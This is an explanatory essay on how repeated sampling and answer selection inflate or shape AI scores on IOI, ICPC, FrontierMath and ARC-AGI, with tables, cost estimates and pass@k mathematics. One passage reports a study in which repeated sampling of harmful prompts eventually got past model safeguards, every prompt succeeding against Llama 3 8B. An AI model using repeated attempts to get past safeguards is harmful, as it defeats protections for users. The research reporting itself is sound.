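A few months later, OpenAI ran o3, the successor to o1, on the same six IOI problems. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem from the full problem statement, without splitting it into subtasks, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate. With this simple selection rule, o3 scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold, while staying within the submission limit. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but the model's training data ended before the contest took place.

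OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to the way o3 checks its work within a single attempt. For a problem that is hard to verify, the model often writes a second program that tries every possibility, which is too slow to submit but simple enough to trust. It then runs both programs on small inputs and compares their outputs. In one example, o3 tested its fast program this way on random strings of up to four letters.

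Checking a solution against a slow but trustworthy program does some of what o1-ioi's external pipeline did with generated inputs, and it has one advantage over clustering. Clustering shows only which programs agree with one another, whereas the slow program supplies the correct output, so the model can find and fix an error before the attempt ends. Each attempt then uses more computing but is more likely to be correct, so less depends on selection.

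The comparison does not show how much self-testing contributed, because the earlier model could also run and revise its code during an attempt, and o3 had received more training in general. It is also unclear how much the submission rule helped. Samadi and colleagues tried a similar rule on another model, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, and the model scored 277.36 points, compared with 300.10 when programs were chosen at random.

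o3's Codeforces rating of 2724 still relied on an external selector, a learned scoring function that ranked 1,162 samples per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists eight problems for which between 6 and 14 of those samples were correct. Ten random submissions per problem would have solved fewer than one of the eight on average, but the ranked submissions solved six. On five other problems with one to four correct samples each, the ranked submissions solved none.

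### GenCluster and the 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI did not release o1-ioi or its scoring function. Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA built a similar open system, GenCluster, and tested it on the 2025 IOI problems. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published, to generate 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in total.

GenCluster groups programs by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, much as o1-ioi did, but ranks the clusters with a tournament. The program with the longest reasoning in each cluster represents it in ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match the model reads both programs and picks the better one, and the clusters with the most wins rank highest. The system then submits up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

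The researchers ran several other selectors on the same candidates. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score for the same model with one program per problem, though with its own prompts and test software.

| Programs generated | Rule for choosing submissions | IOI 2025 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
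| 1 per problem | none | 244 |
| 5,000 per subtask | longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| 5,000 per subtask | largest clusters | 299.87 |
| 5,000 per subtask | random | 300.10 |
| 5,000 per subtask | clusters with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| 50 per subtask | tournament | 332.27 |
| 5,000 per subtask | tournament with random representatives | 406.49 |
| 5,000 per subtask | full tournament | 446.75 |

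All the scores except the first allow up to 50 submissions per problem. The gold threshold was 438.3.

Choosing 50 submissions at random from a pool of 5,000 candidates scores no better on average than choosing 50 at random from a smaller pool. Both score below the 332.27 points that the tournament got from 50 candidates per subtask. When the tournament chose the submissions, increasing the pool from 50 to 5,000 added 114 points, because the larger pool contained more of the rare correct programs and the tournament could find some of them.

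Submitting programs from the largest clusters, the closest equivalent of a majority vote, scored the same as random choice, although voting works well on AIME questions. Samadi and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of the problems, for which the model rarely writes a correct program.

The longest-reasoning rule did worse than random choice when applied to the whole pool, but using it to choose each cluster's representative raised the tournament's score by 40 points. One explanation is that long reasoning across the whole pool often means the model was confused or working on a hopeless approach. Programs within a cluster already behave alike, so longer reasoning there may more often reflect careful handling of details.

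The tournament also missed solutions. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters, but a problem's subtasks have to share its 50 submissions. Testing on more inputs separated correct programs from incorrect ones more cleanly but also split the pool into more clusters, making them harder to rank. Going beyond ten matches per cluster brought little further improvement.

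The score of 446.75 comes from a single run and exceeds the gold threshold by only about eight points. A version that ranked clusters by average score instead of wins also passed the threshold, with 441.11, so luck is a less likely explanation. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens and ranking them took as many again. That is roughly six times the total for NVIDIA's later entry at the 2026 IMO.

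### Learning from the judge's verdicts

GenCluster generates all its programs before it submits any. Later systems use failed submissions to write better programs, as a human contestant would. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. The model generates 40 programs per round, for up to 50 rounds per subtask. From the second round on, its prompt includes earlier incorrect programs with the judge's verdicts and scores, along with successful programs from other subtasks of the same problem.

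Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28 on the 2025 problems, one point above the gold threshold, using at most 2,000 generations. Ficek and colleagues found that the same model earned 37.2% of the available points, or about 223, with one program per problem. The extra attempts, selection and feedback together nearly doubled its score.

Yang and colleagues say their procedure follows the official rules, but they give the limit as 50 rounds per subtask, while the IOI allows 50 submissions per problem. If every round ends in a submission, a problem with several subtasks could exceed the IOI limit. They also say the model can reach a score of 507.66 within 5,000 generations. That would take 125 rounds at 40 programs per round, so 439.28 is the safer score to compare with human results.

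GenCorrect, a method from Ficek and colleagues, submits up to 50 programs per problem over five rounds. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs, and ten are submitted, chosen for differences in their code. The next prompt includes the subtask scores and some of the best programs so far. On the 2025 problems, the larger of the two models tested, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. The same model reached 505 when it wrote 200 independent programs per problem and all of them were graded. With feedback, it scored nearly as high using a quarter as many submissions, but it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200.

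Verdicts helped less on problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where a program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC with GenCorrect solved 9.0 of the 12 problems from the 2025 World Finals after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare pass or fail gives the model less information than scores on each subtask.

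The ICPC also penalizes failed attempts. It ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by time, adding 20 minutes for every rejected submission on a problem that the team eventually solves. Yang and colleagues report that Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved ten of the 12 problems from up to 1,000 programs each, eight of them within 100 submissions. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would carry a penalty of 33 hours in a five-hour contest. This would not undermine the claim to a gold medal, because the penalty only breaks ties and the fourth-placed human team solved nine problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solves about five of the 12.

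OpenAI solved all 12 problems at the same contest with an ensemble of general reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that GPT-5 solved eleven of them and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level. In 2026, a later OpenAI system solved all five problems in an exhibition match against the AtCoder World Tour finalists and won. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described it as a model with a small harness that increases the computing used at answer time. After two hours, the system had tried the two hardest problems several times without solving either, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them.

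### Do equal rules make a fair comparison?

At the 2026 IOI in August, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC live, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the official winner, Xu Qiwen of China (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). The NVIDIA run was unofficial and unsupervised, but it kept to the contest's time limit, had no internet access and made no more than 50 submissions per problem. To the researchers' knowledge, no AI system had outscored the best human on an IOI problem set before.

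This is arguably fair because the rules limit only what contestants send to the judge. Human contestants also try ideas on their own machines, write slow programs to check fast ones and throw most of their work away. On this view, a system that writes 1,800 programs and submits 50 is doing the same thing faster.

The submission limit affects AI systems much more than human contestants. A person who used all 50 submissions on each of three problems in a five-hour session would have to submit a program every two minutes. Few people could write new programs that fast, so for them the limit mainly prevents blind guessing. For an AI system, the limit can determine the medal. OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points with the limit and 362.14 without it. The rules don't limit the number of candidate programs because no human could write enough of them for it to matter.

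As at the IMO, the time limit hardly restrains a system that works in parallel. OpenAI adjusted for this in its Codeforces simulations, where faster solutions earn more points. It gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts, rather than a score based on its own speed. No equally simple adjustment exists for the thousands of candidates a system generates but never submits.

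Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were compared under the same time and submission limits but not with equal resources. They used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs during the contest. The result is good evidence that the system can solve these problems with a lot of computing power and access to a judge. It is less clear how reliably it would beat the winner. Five later runs of the standard GenCorrect procedure on the same problems averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with the lowest just short of Xu's score.

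Because the rules strongly favour extra attempts, the team accepted a model that was worse on a single attempt but could generate far more candidates before time ran out. Before the contest, they converted the model to a less precise number format and turned on multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead. Together these changes made it 3.7 times as fast. On the 2025 problems, the faster configuration scored 52.8% of the points with one program per problem, down from 59.4%.

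## FrontierMath: counting a problem as solved if any run solves it

A contest judge accepts a limited number of submissions, but an organisation that runs its own benchmark can grade as many answers as it likes. Epoch AI has graded repeated attempts at FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a large part of it. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original version, which kept 290 problems private in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4. In each run, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits one answer to each problem.

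FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so even a thousand random guesses would have almost no chance of including the right one. A model can still reach a correct answer without a valid argument, for example by extending a pattern from small cases. In a comment on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a mathematician who contributed problems wrote that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. One success in many runs is therefore good evidence that a model can find the answer, but weaker evidence that it could prove the answer correct.

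### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, the best single-run score on Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes an experiment on how far the score would rise if a problem counted as solved when any of many runs solved it. Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N, so that each doubling of the number of runs adds the same number of points. If that held indefinitely, enough runs would solve the whole benchmark.

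Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 problems 32 times, at the model's medium reasoning setting and with ten times the usual token limit.

| Runs (N) | pass@N | Gain from doubling, in points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | 134 |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the one before. Extending that trend, Epoch AI expected doubling to 64 runs to add half a point and further runs to add nothing. It guessed that GPT-5's ceiling was below 50%.

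The 46% score depends on using the answer key to identify correct answers. Majority voting might achieve some of the 17-point gain over the single-run score without the key, but Epoch AI's post doesn't include a majority-vote score. Voting would almost certainly fail to select the correct answer to problems that GPT-5 solved in only one or two runs.

To test whether more attempts would solve more problems, Epoch AI drew ten of the 125 problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that 100 more attempts would solve much more of the benchmark, but ten problems is a small sample. If a tenth of the 125 had been solvable, the sample would have missed all of them about a third of the time.

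Even after 132 failed attempts, we can't tell whether a model has a tiny chance of solving a problem or none. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of solving it is 1 in 1,024 per attempt, so the model would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

Epoch AI then pooled these 32 runs with 95 others, which used various models and harnesses. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that none of the other runs solved, whereas 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the pool with web search, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results. Access to the literature probably led to more new solutions than repeated attempts by GPT-5 did.

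The estimate in the post's title starts from this 57%. Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of everything else, assuming none of the gains overlapped. That gives a ceiling of 70% for the models of the time. Epoch AI presents the last steps as guesswork.

### Why the gains shrink

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the model's success rate on each problem. How pass@k grows with k therefore depends on how p varies between problems.

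Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems. A model solves 50 easy ones 90% of the time and 50 hard ones 30% of the time, and cannot solve the other 100. The table shows how many problems it would solve at least once, on average.

| Attempts (k) | Easy | Hard | Impossible | pass@k | Gain from doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 30.0% | |
| 2 | 49.5 | 25.5 | 0 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
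| 4 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 0 | 44.0% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 0 | 48.6% | 4.6 |
| 16 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 0 | 49.9% | 1.4 |
| 32 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.1 |

The second attempt solves most of the easy problems that the first one missed, and nearly all the later gains come from the hard problems. By the sixteenth attempt, the model has solved almost every problem it can solve, and pass@k stays at 50% no matter how many more attempts it makes.

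GPT-5 began at almost the same score as this imaginary model, but its gains lasted longer. The fifth doubling of the number of runs added 1.5 points to GPT-5's score, compared with 0.1 in the example. Some of the problems GPT-5 could solve must therefore have had success rates far below 30%.

The effect of such rare successes is the subject of work by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They start from a pattern that the team behind *Large Language Monkeys*, which also tried repeated sampling on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Lite, had found in mathematics:

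−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 0.5, for example, a model needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. This is surprisingly slow, given that the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

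Problems with very small success rates explain the difference. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. Suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For large k, the share still unsolved is then

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1−p)^k f(p) dp ≈ C ∫₀^∞ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The middle step replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is accurate when p is small, as it is for nearly all the problems still unsolved when k is large. The gamma function, Γ(b), is a constant for any given b. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common, b is 1 and pass@k is exactly k/(k+1), so ten attempts leave one problem in 11 unsolved and a hundred leave one in 101.

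Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires this kind of density near zero. They tested the account on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts, where a "success" meant getting past a model's safeguards. Failure rates fell exponentially on each item, while the averages across items usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the harmful prompts. Every prompt got past its safeguards within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the fall in its average failure rate.

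This power law approaches 100% because it includes no problems with p exactly zero. If a share z of problems is impossible, pass@k approaches 1 − z, and once k is large, each doubling adds a fixed fraction, 2^(−b), of the previous gain. For GPT-5, each doubling added on average about 0.73 times as much as the one before. If that rate continued, further runs would add about four percentage points, for a ceiling of around 50%. Epoch AI's straight-line trend gives a ceiling of just under 47%, and 32 runs are too few to decide between the two estimates.

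Schaeffer and colleagues propose first estimating how success rates are distributed across problems, then calculating pass@k from that distribution, rather than extending the pass@k curve. Their method uses the number of problems with no successes to estimate how many have success rates too small to measure. In tests on synthetic data, it estimated the exponent b with roughly a tenth of the error of the usual curve fit.

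### Reliability or new problems?

A later model could have scored 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 just by reliably solving the problems that earlier models had solved at least once. Epoch AI suggested checking how much of any improvement came from these problems and how much from problems no model had solved before. The single-run scores below come from both Epoch AI and OpenAI, and cover both standard models and "Pro" systems, which use more computing per answer.

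| Model | Problem set | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | original | 29% | |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 51.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | original | 52.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87% | 88% |
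| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | | 98% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, but not the same six each time. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, a pass@2 of 17%. It therefore solved only four problems both times, a pass^2 of about 8%.

By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the Tier 4 record from nine problems to 15. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the 15 included 11 of the 13 problems that models had solved before and four new ones. An earlier success by any model was a strong predictor, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 85% of the previously solved problems and 11% of the rest. But the four new problems made up most of the six-problem increase, because the nine in the previous record were all among the 13.

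GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, only one of which no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to that problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The standard GPT-5.4 solved 18 problems at least once in ten runs, including another that no model had solved before. With a single answer per problem, Pro thus scored as high as the standard model did with ten answers when the answer key was used to select a correct one. Across all runs, models had now solved 20 of the 48 problems.

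OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on Tiers 1 to 3, or about 152 problems. That is fewer than the 165 problems that at least one run had solved by October 2025. Greater reliability on those 165 problems could account for the whole score, though the model may also have solved some new ones.

Errors in the benchmark accounted for part of the ceiling. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its October estimate of the ceiling had allowed for errors in 10%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set of 12 June, for which Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

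If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong on every attempt, as it would be on an impossible problem. Such errors probably caused some of the plateau in GPT-5's scores. They also weakened Epoch AI's projection that a model would score 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. About a third of the problems in the original set had fatal errors, so a score of 70% was barely attainable.

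The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 went from 35.4%, or 17 of 48 problems, to about 75%, or roughly 31 of the 41 private problems in the new set. The correction does not quite explain the whole increase. Even if GPT-5.5 had previously failed all 12 repaired problems and all seven removed ones, solving every repaired problem would have brought it only to 29, so different settings or luck must account for the rest.

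The same counting helps separate new solutions from repaired problems in the latest scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. Models up to GPT-5.4 had solved at most 20 of these 40, and at most 12 of the rest were repaired problems. If the same two problems stayed public, that leaves at least eight that Epoch AI had not needed to change and that no run up to GPT-5.4 had solved. Astra's improvement on Tier 4 therefore did not come only from solving previously solved problems more reliably.

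The totals for Tiers 1 to 3 cannot settle the question. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87%, or about 248 of the 285 private problems. That is 83 more than models had solved by October 2025, but Epoch AI had repaired 123 problems in these tiers.

None of these scores directly tests the forecast that the models of October 2025 would level off below 70%. A direct test would require many more runs of those models, preferably on the corrected problems.

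### OpenAI's score for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. It said that o3 had used a great deal of computing at answer time. The bar in its chart had two shades, with the darker one ending at about 8%, and readers argued over whether the 25% counted problems solved with a single answer or problems solved at least once in many attempts. The system apparently submitted one answer per problem. If so, the 25% was a legitimate score, though OpenAI did not disclose how much computing was used to reach it.

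Epoch AI's tests of o3 and o3-mini did not reproduce OpenAI's numbers. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini on its high setting scored 32% on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. The essay also cites a score of 20% with eight attempts, apparently without the tool. Access to Python may therefore have helped o3-mini more than seven extra attempts did.

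Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing or a different set of problems. OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290. The choice of problems alone cannot explain the o3-mini gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3-mini failed every other problem, it would still have scored about 20%.

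Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in a comment on the essay that OpenAI had used far longer reasoning times than users could. This is the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Both organisations could accurately call their results single-attempt scores, but a user could not have obtained OpenAI's 32% from the public model.

### Fixed budgets and extra attempts on open problems

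A later Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, limits how much each attempt can cost. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 conjectures he considered the most difficult and interesting among those still open in August 2026. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a test of five models on this set. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that the Lean checker accepted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

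Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A user could obtain all five results because the Lean checker accepted each proof. A user would have no such assurance for the 134 problems GPT-5 solved on the older benchmark. But the five results can't be compared with the other models' zeros, because those models got only one attempt at each conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore keeps 3% as Astra's benchmark score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with roughly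 $10,000 in the benchmark run.

Problem 1 shows how much the score depends on the budget limit. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed multiple of 2^n. Astra disproved this during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded the result. With a limit of $450, Astra would have scored three out of 68. The recalculation is imperfect because the harness showed Astra about $140 remaining when it had really spent $300, and Astra may have paced its work accordingly.

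Astra resolved none of the other 63 conjectures. It made 172 completed attempts at 56 of them, or about three each, which is too few to distinguish hard problems from impossible ones. A model that solves a problem one time in three would fail three times in a row 30% of the time, and a model that solves it one time in 20 would do so 86% of the time.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page separates benchmark runs from Epoch AI's other attempts and from outside solutions, so the later results do not change Astra's score. But at least 12 of the conjectures Astra failed to solve were solved within two months by other systems or by people.

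## ARC-AGI: from 1,024 samples per puzzle to counting every action

FrontierMath Erdős limits the cost of each attempt. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, sets no fixed cost limit on most tests, but since December 2024 it has required a cost figure with every score. It introduced this requirement when it published results for o3-preview, an OpenAI model that had generated up to 1,024 samples per puzzle.

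An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds.

ARC Prize's rules allow two guesses per test grid, and one of them must match the correct grid in every cell, so random guessing has almost no chance of success. The second guess helps when a system's answers are split between two interpretations of a puzzle. If a wrong answer is slightly more common than the right one, a vote over many samples usually picks it, but the two most common answers would almost always include the right one.

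### o3-preview with 6 samples and with 1,024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish, and on 400 public ones. OpenAI chose the two settings for the number of samples per puzzle.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
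| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private puzzles, the larger run used about 172 times as much computing and scored 11.8 points higher, or about 1.6 points for each doubling of the number of samples. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing produced more samples, not longer ones. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many samples ran in parallel.

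At the listed prices, the smaller run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved, and the larger run cost about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

OpenAI did not disclose how the system reduced its samples to two guesses. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, speculated that an evaluator model guided a search through chains of reasoning. Interconnects interpreted the results as relying on parallel generation, like o1's votes over 64 samples. A vote would be practical here because grids are easy to compare cell by cell. Model developers have no access to the semi-private answers, so the system almost certainly chose its guesses without them. The 87.5% is therefore a score after selection, and pass@1,024 on the same samples would have been at least as high.

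OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so users could not have obtained its score. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power available at answer time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same semi-private puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At high, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because it covered too few puzzles. If the missing answers were counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

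The two models were also trained differently. OpenAI said it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, while the released o3 had no direct training on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview without that training, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from the training, the number of samples or other changes to the model.

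### What the answers cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other models. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with six samples each. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens in December 2025. It now lists $66,772 for the same run.

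Dividing the two totals by 111 million tokens gives prices of about $60 and $600 per million tokens. At each of the three prices, the semi-private runs cost the following amounts per puzzle.

| Price per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| about $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 |
| about $600 (March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

The $66,772 figure appears to be left over from the March revision, since 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost about $8,900. The six-sample semi-private run would have cost about $20,000 at the March price, over the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, but it costs $2,680 at the current price, which is within the limit. Token and sample counts don't change with price, so they are a useful supplement to cost.

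ARC Prize had already argued, when it tested o1, that scores alone no longer show which of two systems is better if they use different amounts of computing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) applied this argument to o3-preview. On ARC Prize's chart, o1 reached at most 32%, but no o1 result cost the same as an o3-preview result. The cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times as much computing as o1 on its low setting, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times as much. The chart therefore could not show how much of the rise to 88% came from a better model.

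Forethought guessed that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to beat 88% at the same cost as human labour. They took less than two. By 2026, ARC Prize had verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Per puzzle, Gemini cost about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people, and almost 9,000 times less than ARC Prize's current estimate for o3-preview, which scored 87.5%.

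It is fair to call the 87.5% score inflated as a measure of what OpenAI's customers could soon use, but much less fair to call it inflated as a sign of AI progress, because later models scored higher at a tiny fraction of the cost. Extra sampling also explains only part of the score, since o3-preview reached 75.7% with six samples, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Chollet argued that no amount of computing would have got GPT-4 to such a score.

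*ARC-AGI-3* says that developers have probably trained recent models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The fall in cost may therefore reflect better preparation for this kind of puzzle as well as general improvement, so other expensive scores may not become cheap as quickly.

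### How ARC-AGI-3 charges for trial and error

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people's successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

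The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, gives the official scorer's formula for each completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so any level completed within that limit scores at least 4%.

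Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a level on each try, and every try takes as many actions as the human baseline. Success on the first try scores 1, success on the second scores 1/4, on the third 1/9, and so on. If the agent can make five tries, its expected score is

0.3 × (1 + 0.7/4 + 0.7²/9 + 0.7³/16 + 0.7⁴/25) ≈ 0.38

The agent's pass@5 would be 83%, and its pass@1 would be 30%. Under ARC Prize's rule, four extra tries add only eight points.

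This calculation assumes that actions before a reset still count. *ARC-AGI-3* implies this, since it says the score should cover all the actions an agent takes on first exposure, both to explore and to carry out a plan. A reset normally restarts only the current level. According to ARC Prize's technical documentation, it restarts the whole game if the agent has taken no action since the last level change, so two resets in a row always restart the whole game.

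An agent that had already worked out a game's solution would benefit from starting over, because it could repeat the winning moves without exploring. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on all the public games. In its Kaggle contest and on its unverified leaderboard, ARC Prize therefore turns every full reset into a level reset and lets an agent start each game only once. The human players similarly had one attempt per game. They could restart their current level at any time but could not return to completed levels.

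ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries as actions. A system could consider 1,000 possible moves and make one, and only that one would count. The extra computing would increase the cost of the run but would not lower the score.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

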